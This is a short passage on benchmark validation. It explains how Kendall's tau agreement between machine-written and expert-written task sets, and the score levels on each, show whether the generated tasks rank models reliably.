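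Tau between the two human sets shows how much agreement to expect from tests of this size. If it is 0.6, and tau between the machine set and each human set is also about 0.6, the machine tasks rank models about as well as the same number of human ones, even though 0.6 looks low. If tau between the machine set and each human set is instead 0.2, the machine tasks probably measure something different. Repeating the random division many times makes the comparison depend less on any one split.

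The same runs also show how hard the machine-written tasks are. If models score 15 points higher on them than on the experts' tasks but stay in the same order and just as far apart, the benchmark still works for comparing models, though its scores overstate how well they would do on the experts' tasks. If the scores also bunch together, the builder needs harder tasks, or many more tasks, to tell the models apart.
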